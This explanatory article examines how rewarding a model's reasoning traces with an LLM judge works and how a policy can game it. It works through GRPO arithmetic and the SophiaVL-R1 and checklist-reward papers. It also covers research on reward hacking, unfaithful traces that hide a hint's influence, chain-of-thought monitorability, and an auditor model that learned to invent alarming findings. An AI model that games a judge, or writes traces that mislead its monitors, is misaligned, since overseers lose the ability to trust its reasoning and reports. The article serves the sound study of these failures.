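# Rewarding a model's reasoning text with an LLM judge: what it trains and how it can be gamed

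## Reasoning traces, rewards and judges

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a train of thought before it answers. This text is called a *reasoning trace*, chain of thought (CoT) or thinking. Developers make such models mainly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a scoring rule rewards the attempts, and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Usually the score depends only on the answer. Some developers and researchers also have a second language model, an *LLM judge*, read and score the trace. They hope to get better reasoning, or a model that does not plan misconduct. But the model being trained, the *policy*, learns whatever raises its score, and a judge can give a trace a high score for reasons unrelated to either aim.

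In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) showed human graders this problem: the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? A reasoning model's trace might read: "Let the numerator be x, so the denominator is 3x − 7. Then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, which gives 5x = 6x − 14 and x = 14. Check: 14/35 is 2/5." The model then answers 14. Traces on harder problems are far longer and less tidy. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, averaged 8,793 thinking tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem on a set from 2024 mathematics contests, according to the company's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

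### How the reward reaches the trace

DeepSeek trained its model with an algorithm named Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, whose central calculation is simple enough to do by hand. For each question the policy writes a group of responses, sixteen in DeepSeek's runs. A scoring rule gives each response a reward, rᵢ. The algorithm then works out the response's *advantage*, which is how much better it scored than the others in its group:

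Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose four of sixteen attempts at the fraction problem reach 14 and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been +3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect on the model's update. If all sixteen succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

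Training then makes responses with positive advantages more probable and responses with negative advantages less probable. The algorithm limits these changes by clipping the gain from shifting a response's probability too far in one update, and by applying a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a single advantage applies to every token in both the trace and the answer.

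Training a trace therefore doesn't require grading it. An *outcome reward*, which depends only on the final answer or the result of the task, reinforces the whole trace of a successful response, including its wrong turns, and discourages a good derivation that ends in a slip. Over many questions, the habits that go with right answers survive. DeepSeek showed this with R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, which it rewarded only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between two markers. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent, although the reward did not target them. "Wait" was nearly absent early on and surged after step 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the permitted response length at about step 8,200,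 so the extra room may account for part of the surge.

The same run shows how little an outcome reward constrains the content of the trace. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single trace and was hard to read, without lowering its score. An outcome reward determines content only under certain conditions. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets these out for a model that predicts whether a solution succeeds. If the validity of the steps determines the outcome, and the model cannot predict the outcome without thinking, then its thinking must contain information about which steps are valid. This argument does not apply when the model can do without the trace. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) is optimistic on similar grounds, because outcome training in effect searches for the traces most useful for reaching a rewarded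 answer and never penalises a thought for its content.

### Rewarding the thinking itself

A *thinking reward* is a training score that depends on the content of the trace. It enters the loop through rᵢ, usually as a term added to the outcome reward, and the later steps stay the same. If all sixteen responses to a question are correct, their outcome rewards tie, and the judge's scores alone determine the advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation then magnifies small differences between those scores. If the judge gives half the traces 0.80 and the other half 0.82, the advantages are −1 and +1.

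Trainers add such a term for three reasons. The first is to improve reasoning, since a judge can credit a good approach that ended in a wrong number, or provide a signal where no program can check the answer. The second is to make stated intentions safer by having the judge mark down traces that plan deception or harm. The third is to make the text readable to people, or a truthful account of how the model reached its answer.

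DeepSeek-R1 is best known for outcome rewards, but its training also used thinking rewards of the latter two kinds. For harmlessness, DeepSeek trained a reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe", and used it to score the entire response, including the trace. For readability, DeepSeek rewarded the proportion of words in the trace that were in the target language, a count that required no judge. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language stable and left math scores about the same, but slightly reduced coding performance. For helpfulness, however, DeepSeek gave its reward model only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning.

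Judges take several forms. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes discriminative reward models, which return only a number, from generative ones, which write a critique that the trainer takes the score from. A *process reward model* scores each reasoning step separately. A *monitor* is a model that reads traces or actions to flag misbehaviour, and it acts as a judge once its verdict is used in the reward.

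### Step-by-step supervision in mathematics

Scoring reasoning steps predates the current reasoning models. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) compared feedback on final answers with feedback on steps in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using grade-school word problems and a 70-billion-parameter model. Final-answer error rates were similar, at 23.5% for a model that learned from answer checks and 22.3% for one that imitated human-written solutions. Trace error, the share of right-answer solutions with at least one wrong step, differed more. A model that saw only five worked solutions and was then trained on final answers had a trace error of 12.4%, even when a reward model picked the best of its 96 samples. With similar selection, models that began by imitating human solutions ended between 3.4% and 4.4%. The estimates are noisy. The 12.4%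 becomes 2.1% if both human raters must find an error and 22.8% if one is enough.

Uesato and colleagues also used their reward models for reinforcement learning, which bears more directly on thinking rewards. The reward model trained on human step labels did no better than the one trained only on whether answers were right. It produced 3.8% trace error and 12.9% final-answer error, against 3.4% and 12.7% for the outcome-trained model. This may be partly because the outcome-trained model's predictions agreed better with the human step labels than with the outcome labels it had learned from. The step-labelled set was also small, at 1,560 solutions.

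At OpenAI, Lightman and colleagues worked at a much larger scale, with 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions to harder competition problems. Their process reward model estimated the probability that each step was right and multiplied these probabilities to score the solution. When used to choose among many sampled solutions, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. On newer examination questions the figure was 72.9%, against 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes. They also argued for process supervision on safety grounds, because it "directly rewards an aligned chain-of-thought", whereas outcomes are only a proxy for aligned behaviour. But they deliberately did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions, so it had no chance to learn the reward model's blind spots. The study is therefore good evidence that a process reward model can rank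 solutions, but it does not show what a policy learns when that ranking becomes its reward.

DeepSeek tried process reward models and gave them up. According to its report, the steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and judging them is also hard because automatic labels may be poor and manual labelling does not scale. The report adds that a learned process reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", or *reward gaming*, where the policy raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Retraining the reward model to keep up takes computing power and complicates the pipeline. "Inevitably" is stronger than the report's evidence, which documents a case where the helpfulness reward model's score rose while the policy's performance on programming problems fell. The *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo,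 Yang and colleagues, 2025), presents a further motive as a hypothesis, that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the policy explores.

DeepSeek acknowledged that process reward models are good at reranking finished answers. The survey by Liu and colleagues similarly finds that they are often better than outcome reward models at selecting among solutions, but that their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning. There, outcome rewards can beat them and gaming can be severe, perhaps because there are too few step labels.

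### Four properties of a trace

Suppose a judge gives a trace a high score. The trace may then have any of four properties, or several at once.

| Property | Meaning | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | The steps are valid and support the answer | Verify the steps |
| Persuasive | A reader or judge rates it highly | Look at the rating |
| Faithful | It reports what actually produced the answer | Change the input or the model's internals and see whether the answer moves |
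| Monitorable | An observer can predict or detect a property of the model's behaviour from it | Compare the observer's verdicts with known behaviour |

A trace for the fraction problem could expand 2(3x − 7) as 6x − 7, still write the correct answer, x = 14, and earn the full outcome reward with unsound algebra. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examines correct answers with unsound reasoning in grade-school mathematics and adds that a model may need its trace to reach the answer even when the derivation in the trace is wrong. Unsound traces can also be persuasive. Lightman and colleagues looked for "convincing wrong-answer solutions", which their best process reward model rated highly despite the wrong answer, because labels on these would improve the model most. Conversely, a sound trace may score badly because it is terse or, like R1-Zero's, mixes languages.

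A reasoning trace is faithful if it shows what caused the model's answer, whether or not the argument is sound. A model might settle on 14 because the prompt gave the number away, then write out flawless algebra. That trace would be sound and persuasive but unfaithful. A trace that records the mistake behind a wrong answer is faithful but unsound. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) warns that longer or more polished traces may still leave out the computation that determined the answer. A judge that favors thoroughness could therefore reward unfaithful traces.

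In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues judge monitorability by how accurately a monitor can predict a specified property of a model's actions. Monitorability therefore depends on both the trace and the monitor. In their example, a monitor that knows no French cannot use a faithful trace written in French, even though the trace contains all the information. A trace can also be monitorable without being faithful. It might misstate why the model is about to tamper with a test file but still make it plain that it will. To measure monitorability, Guan and colleagues multiply the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags by the share of cases without it that the monitor leaves unflagged, so random guessing scores 0.25 and flagging everything scores 0. On such tests, OpenAI found most leading reasoning models of 2025 fairly but not perfectly monitorable.

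A judge given only the trace can, in principle, check whether the reasoning is sound, but its score necessarily measures how persuasive the trace is to the judge. Faithfulness and monitorability depend on how the trace relates to something outside it, so the judge can't verify either.

### The hint experiment

To test faithfulness, researchers add something to the prompt that could influence the model's answer, then check whether the trace mentions it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer, and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's choice. The traces often omitted the hint and gave other reasons for the hinted option. The method builds on 2023 work with models that reasoned step by step only when prompted.

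It can be hard to tell which answers the hint caused. Guan and colleagues give the example of a four-option question with the hint "A professor at Stanford has indicated the answer is D." Suppose a model guesses at random without the hint, and with it follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise. It then picks D in 25% of runs without the hint and 85% with it. The hint caused 0.80/0.85, or 94%, of the D answers in the runs that included it. An experimenter who sees only the two rates can be sure only that the hint caused at least (0.85 − 0.25)/0.85, or about 71%, of them, and cannot tell which ones.

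Later studies found that reasoning traces often acknowledged hints, though rates varied widely between models. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 open-weight models and found that traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where it influenced the answer. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The grader was a language model, and with a different grading method OLMo-3.1-32B-Think's rate fell from 81.0% to 71.9%, while GPT-OSS-120B's rose from 84.9% to 94.7%. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), neither the trace nor the answer acknowledged the hint in 11.8% of influenced cases. When the trace did acknowledge it, the answer shown to the user omitted it 55.4% of the time, so someone who reads only the answers would miss many of the cases that the traces reveal.

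Researchers also dispute what the test measures. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint at all. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) counts only traces that state a decision to act on the cue, not those that merely mention it, and finds that the rate depends on where and how the cue reaches the model. A model can also mention a hint that made no difference to its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tested whether acknowledging a cue is related to the cue's effect inside the model. It used activation patching, which copies internal activations from one run into another to see whether the answer changes. Across 30 traces, the correlation between acknowledgement and the measured internal effect was 0.006. The sample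 was small and the experimenters had picked the traces for showing a strong effect, so the study leaves open whether acknowledgement tracks influence.

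## Two thinking rewards worked through

SophiaVL-R1 and Thinking Checklist Reward both add a judge's score for the trace to an outcome reward. SophiaVL-R1 is a model trained on text and image questions, most of which have a checkable answer. Thinking Checklist Reward covers open-ended requests, such as writing a podcast script, where the outcome reward is also a score from a model. Both papers print their prompts, formulas and weights, so a reader can follow the calculation from the judge's score to the advantage.

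### SophiaVL-R1: one score for the whole trace

In *SophiaVL-R1* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Fan, Feng and colleagues wanted to distinguish right answers that rest on sound reasoning from right answers that do not. In one of their geometry examples, two lines from a point B touch a circle at A and C, a third tangent crosses them at E and F, and BA is 20. The task is to find the perimeter of triangle BEF. Tangents from the same point are equal, so the perimeter is BA + BC, or 40. One reasoning trace derived this. Another treated BE and BF as equal to BA and BC, got a total of 80, and then halved it for no stated reason. Both answered 40 and would earn the same outcome reward, but the team's scorer gave the sound trace 0.9 and the flawed one 0.3.

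To build that scorer, Fan and colleagues collected 470,331 responses that Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, an open vision-language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote during GRPO training. A 72-billion-parameter model from the same family then rated the reasoning in each response from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. Its prompt listed five dimensions:

- logical soundness: each step follows from the last;
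- correct reasoning: the methods and facts are right;
- error identification: the trace has no flaws or unsupported assumptions;
- language consistency: the trace keeps to one language;
- redundancy: the trace avoids repetition and irrelevant steps.

Fan and colleagues prompted the judge to be strict, to look at the reasoning rather than the final answer, and to return only a number. They then used rules to remove noisy samples and evened out the scores by keeping 5,000 to 15,000 traces in each tenth of the scale. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on the remaining 156,703 traces to return a score for a question and its trace.

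The small model therefore learned to reproduce the large model's judgments, including its mistakes. Two of the five dimensions, language and redundancy, concern presentation, so a trace can score higher on them without any change to its mathematics. The scorer was also sometimes lenient. On a problem about stacked triangles, one trace first gave the angle as 150°, then revised this to the correct 75° using the false equation 180° − 150° = 30° + 45°. The scorer gave this trace 0.7 and a clean derivation 0.9. Fan and colleagues chose a single score for the whole trace because a policy can exploit a step-by-step scorer by repeating valid steps or adding empty ones.

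### The trust weight and the annealing term

The policy was again Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct. Fan and colleagues trained it for 1,500 steps with groups of eight responses, and computed each response's reward as

Rᵢ = outcomeᵢ + γ × 0.3 × e^(−step/1500) × thinkingᵢ

The 0.3 is a fixed weight, and γ is a trust weight, which gives Trust-GRPO its name. For each question, the algorithm averages the trace scores of the responses with right answers (μc) and of those with wrong answers (μw). γ is 1 unless μw is higher, in which case it is e^(μc − μw), on the reasoning that the scorer is probably unreliable for that question. In one of the paper's examples, on whether a graph contains a cycle, γ was 0.49, so the traces behind wrong answers scored about 0.71 higher on average than those behind right ones.

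Trace scores lie between 0 and 1, so μc − μw is at least −1 and γ is at least e^(−1), or about 0.37. It reaches this minimum only if the traces for all right answers score 0 and the traces for all wrong answers score 1. Even then, the policy receives about 37% of the thinking reward.

The annealing term, e^(−step/1500), is meant to shift influence towards the outcome reward as training goes on. It falls from 1 to e^(−1), or about 0.37, the same value as the trust weight's minimum. A perfect trace is therefore worth up to 0.30 at the start of training and up to 0.11 at the end, or 0.04 if the trust weight is also at its minimum.

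For multiple-choice and numerical questions, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. A bonus of at most 0.3 cannot lift a wrong answer above a right one, so the thinking reward only reorders responses with the same outcome. For example, a group might have four right answers, whose traces score 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, and four wrong answers, whose traces score 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9. The averages are 0.2 and 0.8, so γ is e^(−0.6), or 0.55. At the start of training, the right answers have advantages of +0.96 or +1.04, depending on their traces, and the wrong answers −1.04 or −0.96. Without the trust weight, the figures would be +0.92 or +1.07, and −1.07 or −0.92. With or without the weight, right answers have positive advantages and wrong answers negative ones. The weight halves the already small difference between responses with the same outcome.

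### What the thinking reward added

The finished model beat plain GRPO on all seven benchmarks in the paper. MathVista and MathVerse test visual mathematics, MMMU covers many academic subjects, ChartQA covers charts, and the other three test general visual ability. Scores are percentages, except for MME's, which is a point total.

| Training | MathVista | MathVerse | MMMU | ChartQA | MMBench | MMStar | MME |
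|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 44.0 | 57.4 | 86.3 | 83.3 | 64.3 | 2306.0 |
| Plain GRPO | 69.9 | 45.3 | 58.0 | 87.2 | 83.4 | 65.6 | 2298.2 |
| Thinking reward, no trust weight or annealing | 67.4 | 46.3 | 56.7 | 86.3 | 82.6 | 65.0 | 2366.8 |
| Thinking reward, annealing only | 70.2 | 47.8 | 60.0 | 87.8 | 83.7 | 65.2 | 2363.3 |
| Trust weight and annealing, untrained scorer | 68.4 | 47.9 | 57.0 | 87.7 | 84.0 | 65.7 | 2347.1 |
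| Full SophiaVL-R1 | 71.3 | 48.8 | 61.3 | 88.5 | 85.4 | 66.7 | 2403.8 |

Adding the thinking reward without the two safeguards (third row) left the policy below plain GRPO on five of the seven benchmarks, and its outcome reward was visibly unstable during training. Fan and colleagues suggest that the policy over-exploited the thinking reward. That is plausible, but they did not examine the traces from that run to see what the policy was exploiting. With annealing but no trust weight, the model beat plain GRPO on six benchmarks. Adding the trust weight raised each of the six percentage scores by 0.7 to 1.7 points.

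Training the scorer also appears to matter. With the off-the-shelf three-billion-parameter model as judge, the policy scored lower than plain GRPO on MathVista and MMMU and higher on the other five benchmarks, in one case by 0.1 points. This variant looks better in the paper's first version (May 2025) because the row labelled GRPO in the ablation table almost exactly repeats the untrained model's scores from the main results.

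Most of these differences are small. The MathVista scores come from its 1,000-question "testmini" split, so the lead of 71.3 over 69.9 amounts to 14 questions. The tables give one score per variant with no error margins, and another training run could reorder variants with close scores. The leads on MathVerse (3.5 points) and MMMU (3.3) are more substantial. Better outcome-based training can also compete. A model trained first to imitate worked examples and then with plain GRPO scored 89.2 on ChartQA, above SophiaVL-R1's 88.5, though it trailed on the other six benchmarks.

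Fan and colleagues tested two changes to the safeguards. Replacing the exponential decay with a linear one gave 70.2 on MathVista and 84.1 on MMBench. They also based trust on the scorer's consistency, by sampling three scores per trace and setting the weight to e raised to minus their variance. This gave 69.1 on MathVista, below plain GRPO, and 85.1 on MMBench. The result is unsurprising, because the variance of three scores between 0 and 1 is at most 2/9, so the weight never drops below 0.80. A scorer that gives the same wrong score every time would also keep its full weight.

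### Thinking Checklist Reward: criteria for each request

Open-ended requests have no right answer to check a judge against, so *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge criteria specific to each request. The method starts from 13,827 preference pairs, each made up of a request, a better answer and a weaker one. The pairs come from four public datasets in which people or GPT-4 had rated or compared answers. For each pair, OpenAI's GPT-4o infers what the better answer covers and the weaker one misses, and turns this into a checklist of things to think about. One item reads "Assumption validation (addressing implicit assumptions within the user's question)". Checklists have three to seven items, and three-quarters of them have five.

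GPT-4o writes each checklist from two answers without a reasoning trace, so the checklist is a guess about the thinking that would lead to the better answer. Liu and colleagues sorted 5,000 of the checklist items by the behaviour they call for. The most common kinds were grounding the reasoning in the context (18.5%), adapting to the user (17.2%) and planning a complete answer (15.9%). Checking evidence made up 7.3% and tracking explicit constraints 4.1%.

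During training, a judge from Alibaba's Qwen3 family reads each trace alongside its checklist. It is prompted to look for flaws first and then rate every item as very poor (2), poor (4), adequate (6), good (8) or excellent (10). The published prompt has no slot for the user's request or the model's final answer, so the judge can rate how well a trace covers the checklist but can't compare the trace with either of them.

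The item scores then pass through three formulas:

checklist reward = (mean item score − 6) ÷ 4, or 0 if that is negative

surplus = checklist reward − ratio × outcome reward, or 0 if that is negative

total reward = 0.9 × outcome reward + 0.1 × format reward + 0.05 × surplus

The outcome reward comes from a separate reward model that reads only the final answer, and Liu and colleagues rescale its score to between 0 and 1. The format reward is 1 if the response puts its trace and answer between the proper markers. The ratio is a running average of the checklist reward divided by the outcome reward, with each new response given a weight of 1%.

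The subtraction in the second formula removes the part of the checklist reward that the outcome reward already predicts. When GPT-4o scored the traces and answers of Qwen3 models of several sizes, the two scores correlated at 0.46 to 0.50. Good traces tend to come with good answers, so without the subtraction the policy would be rewarded twice for the same improvement. But a correlation of 0.5 means the answer scores account for only a quarter of the variance in the checklist scores, which therefore also contain a good deal that the answer scores do not.

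Suppose a trace gets item scores of 8, 8, 6 and 10. The mean is 8, so the checklist reward is (8 − 6) ÷ 4 = 0.5. If the answer's outcome reward is 0.6 and the ratio is 0.5, the surplus is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. With correct formatting, the total reward is 0.54 for the outcome + 0.10 for formatting + 0.01 for the surplus = 0.65. An equally good answer with an adequate trace has a checklist reward of 0 and a total of 0.64. A very poor trace would give the same total, because the formula does not distinguish between traces that are adequate or worse.

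Because of the subtraction, the same trace earns a larger bonus when it comes with a worse answer. The trace above would have a surplus of 0.05 with an outcome reward of 0.9, but 0.4 with an outcome reward of 0.2. The outcome reward still dominates the total, which is 0.91 in the first case and 0.30 in the second. But the thinking term alone is highest when the judge scores a trace highly and the trace's quality does not carry over into the answer.

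### Small weights and tied outcomes

A bonus of 0.01 can affect the advantages as much as an outcome reward that ranges from 0 to 1. If four of eight responses total 0.65 and the other four 0.64, the standard deviation is 0.005 and the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if half of the answers were right and half wrong. Cutting the weight of the surplus from 0.05 to 0.005 would shrink the gap to 0.001 and the standard deviation to 0.0005, without changing the advantages.

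Liu and colleagues set negative surpluses to zero so that the thinking term would act as a bonus, not a penalty. Dividing by the group's spread undoes this. The four responses without the bonus get an advantage of −1, so training makes them less likely even though their answers were just as good.

The weight does limit the judge's influence when the outcome rewards differ. If the outcome rewards in a group have a standard deviation of 0.1, the same bonus changes a response's advantage by only about 0.11, compared with 2 in the tied group. A reward model that returns fine-grained scores rarely produces exact ties, but the bonus can also decide near ties. Liu and colleagues clip the reward model's raw score to between −25 and 70, and on that scale a bonus of 0.01 offsets a difference of about one point.

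Exact ties occur in SophiaVL-R1's training whenever all eight answers to a multiple-choice or numerical question are right or all are wrong. The published formulas then leave γ undefined, because either μc or μw has no responses to average. The value the program uses hardly matters as long as it is above zero, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any factor shared by the whole group, including the annealing term. If all eight answers are right, and four have traces scored 0.9 and four 0.3, the advantages are +1 and −1 at both the first step and the last. The safeguards therefore have no effect in the groups where the judge alone decides the update. If the gains from annealing in the ablations are real, they must come from groups with mixed outcomes or from tasks with partial credit.

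Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, observed this cancellation in training. Wang trained language-model agents on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text environment, with a reward of 10 for success and a small extra reward for correctly predicting their next observation. Early on, all attempts in a group often failed, and only small terms such as the prediction reward distinguished them. The agents ended up predicting almost perfectly and almost never completing a task. Final success rates were 1% or lower with prediction-reward weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the normalised advantages were of similar size across these weights. Gradually reducing the weight did not prevent the collapse. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the agents did about as well as agents without the prediction reward.

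Wang's prediction reward came from a fixed rule, not an LLM judge. The normalisation also pooled up to 200 individual steps, which allows much larger advantages than a group of eight does. The experiments support the arithmetic, but they do not show that either thinking reward would collapse in the same way, and SophiaVL-R1 evidently did not.

Normalisation also magnifies a judge's random errors. On a five-item checklist, moving one item up by one level adds 0.005 to the total reward, provided the surplus is already positive. If a judge's rating of one item varies randomly between "good" and "excellent", that variation can therefore determine which of several otherwise equal responses training favours. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as a true value plus noise and likewise concludes that dividing by the standard deviation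 helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together. In the formal version in *RAGEN-2* (2026), the minimum error that noise adds to an update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so halving the standard deviation of a group's rewards quadruples that minimum.

Dividing by the standard deviation also allows a policy to learn from a small reward, so simply leaving it out would remove that benefit. *GDPO* (2026) compares methods for training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. The model produced the correct format 76% of the time when trained with ordinary GRPO, and 0% of the time when trained without the division. Normalising each reward separately before combining them gave 81%. If a trainer normalised the thinking reward separately and then applied the weight of 0.05,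 a trace's score would move the advantages in a tied group by 0.05 in either direction, instead of 1.

### Results on open-ended requests

Liu and colleagues trained five models of three to eight billion parameters both with and without the thinking reward, using DAPO, a variant of GRPO that also normalises rewards within groups. GPT-4.1 read pairs of final answers to 480 requests from three benchmarks and picked the better one or declared a tie. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, GPT-4.1 preferred the model trained with the thinking reward. The headline figures weight the three benchmarks equally, and the confidence intervals pool all 480 comparisons.

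| Model | Gain over DAPO | 95% interval, pooled | Gain over the version without subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +8.58 | 0.21 to 16.04 | +8.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +10.92 | 1.88 to 17.54 | +2.83 |
| Llama3.2-3B | +9.25 | 0.62 to 16.67 | +8.83 |
| Llama3.1-8B | +7.67 | −0.63 to 15.00 | +1.67 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | +7.75 | −1.46 to 14.61 | +5.33 |

These effects are large for a term that can add at most 0.05 to the reward. On three of the five models, the gain over DAPO was greater than DAPO's own gain over the untrained model. We would expect this if near ties were common and the judge often settled them, but Liu and colleagues did not measure how often that happened. The intervals are wide, and two include zero. All five models improved, which is better evidence of an effect than any single model's result, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

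The results were more modest on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares each model's answers with those of a fixed reference model. On its length-controlled score, which corrects for LLM evaluators' preference for long answers, the thinking reward came first on all five models. Its lead over the better of the two baselines, DAPO and DPO (which trains directly on the preference pairs), ranged from 0.02 points on Llama3.1-8B to 1.48 on Llama3.2-3B.

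The ablations again suggest that adding the judge's raw score to the reward works poorly. When Liu and colleagues added the checklist reward without subtracting its predictable part, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.1-8B fell below both baselines on the length-controlled score. On Qwen2.5-7B, request-specific checklists did better than both a single checklist for all requests and a prompt asking the judge for one overall rating of the trace.

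OpenAI made both the model that wrote the checklists and the one that compared the answers, so any preferences the two models share could inflate the gains. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also preferred all five models trained with the thinking reward, which makes this less likely, but that check covered only the 80 requests in the smallest benchmark.

### The traces after training

On Qwen2.5-7B, the thinking reward made responses longer during training, while the answers on AlpacaEval 2.0 stayed about the same length, so most of the extra text was probably in the traces. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward improves answers by shaping the thinking. But a policy would also learn to write longer traces if mentioning more considerations satisfied more checklist items. The checklist prompt has no warning against rewarding verbosity by itself, although the prompt for the overall-rating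 baseline does.

In one of the paper's three case studies, the models are asked about the main challenges facing education. The model trained without the thinking reward names a few areas in its trace, such as access and teacher training, and then answers. The model trained with the reward opens its trace with almost the same words, then adds a four-step plan to identify categories, give examples, consider different stakeholders and cover the main issues. The last step reads, "Ensure the answer is comprehensive and covers the most significant issues." A plan like this could score well on a checklist about completeness, yet it would fit almost any question. Its answer is richer and brings in the digital divide, standardised testing and mental health, none of which the plan mentions. In a second case, on automation and jobs, the added text has more substance, discussing a mismatch between workers'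 skills and new jobs that the answer takes up. These examples show what the reward can produce but not what is typical, because Liu and colleagues chose them.

Neither study measured whether training made the traces more faithful. One could test this by running the hint experiment on models trained with and without the thinking reward and comparing how often their traces acknowledge the hint. A simpler check is whether the trace's conclusion matches the final answer, though Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) caution in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* that such agreement is weaker than faithfulness. They used a language model to run this check on five open vision-language models, but not SophiaVL-R1. In their own training runs, reinforcement learning raised accuracy while traces and answers increasingly disagreed, so a higher benchmark score does not imply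 a better match. In *AutoRubric*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of check on their own trace reward.

Monitorability is also untested, since the benchmarks in both papers measure only the quality of answers. People did not rate the results. Some of the preference pairs behind the checklists record human choices between answers, but language models labelled the traces, scored them during training and, for the open-ended requests, compared the final answers. SophiaVL-R1's gains on questions with known answers do not depend on a model's preferences, but more right answers do not show that the reasoning behind them was sounder.

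## What theory predicts a thinking reward will optimise

If a trace's presentation is easier to change than the soundness of its reasoning, a thinking reward should raise the judge's score mostly by changing presentation. This prediction assumes that training moves the policy towards whatever raises the score, and that the score depends partly on soundness and partly on presentation. It also assumes that when two kinds of change would both raise the score, training produces more of the one that is easier to learn.

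### A toy case

An invented example puts numbers on the argument. Suppose a judge's score is

score = 0.6 × soundness + 0.4 × presentation

where both qualities run from 0 to 1. Suppose also that a given amount of training can raise soundness by 0.1 or presentation by 0.5, because a policy learns to number its steps and add a closing check much faster than it learns to reason. Spent on soundness, that training raises the score by 0.06. Spent on presentation, it raises the score by 0.20. Soundness has the larger weight, yet presentation pays more than three times as well. The judge would have to give soundness five-sixths of the weight before the two paid equally.

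Training would improve both qualities, but presentation far more than soundness. Algorithms such as GRPO adjust each of the model's parameters roughly in proportion to how much changing it raises the score. If separate parameters controlled the two qualities, those behind presentation would move more than three times as far, and each unit of movement would improve their quality five times as much. Presentation would then rise about 17 times as much as soundness. It would account for about 92% of the increase in the score, but a trainer who watched only the score would just see it rise steadily.

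In the toy case, presentation cannot exceed 1, so once it reaches that limit, only better reasoning can raise the score. With a real judge there may be no such limit, because the policy can keep finding features that raise the score without improving the reasoning.

The premise about ease of learning has some support from an experiment that did not reward thinking. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice sums such as (36 + 22) × 6. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was right. When trained without suggestions, the model answered 99% of the test questions correctly, so it was able to learn the arithmetic. But in five of the nine runs where the suggestions were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost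 every wrong suggestion in the test. Copying earned less reward than doing the sums but was evidently easier to learn. When the suggestions were right 25% of the time or less, no better than guessing among four options, the model did not learn to follow them. Runs with the same suggestion accuracy differed only in their random seeds, so an easy shortcut makes this result likely but does not guarantee it.

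*Physics of RL*, an online post that models how motivations spread during training, describes a related concept called "learnability", by which some motivations may win because they improve their reward faster than others. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, encountered the problem with an actual LLM judge when they trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. Under two rewards that scored each investigation by itself, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions that it had not established. The judge read whole investigations rather than reasoning traces, but here too, writing like a successful investigator was easier to learn than investigating well. Having the judge compare two investigations of the same target worked better.

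### When the argument fails

The argument fails if the judge is accurate, because its second premise is then false. In the toy case, if the judge gave soundness 95% of the weight, working on soundness would bring almost four times as much reward as working on presentation. However, accuracy on ordinary traces is not enough. Training shifts the policy towards traces the judge overrates, so a judge that is accurate at the start may be wrong about the traces it sees a thousand steps later.

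The reward may also be too weak or too brief to have much effect. A small weight alone does not guarantee a weak effect, because of normalisation. The reward exerts less pressure overall if the judge reads only a small share of the traces in a production run, or if the trainer removes the judge early.

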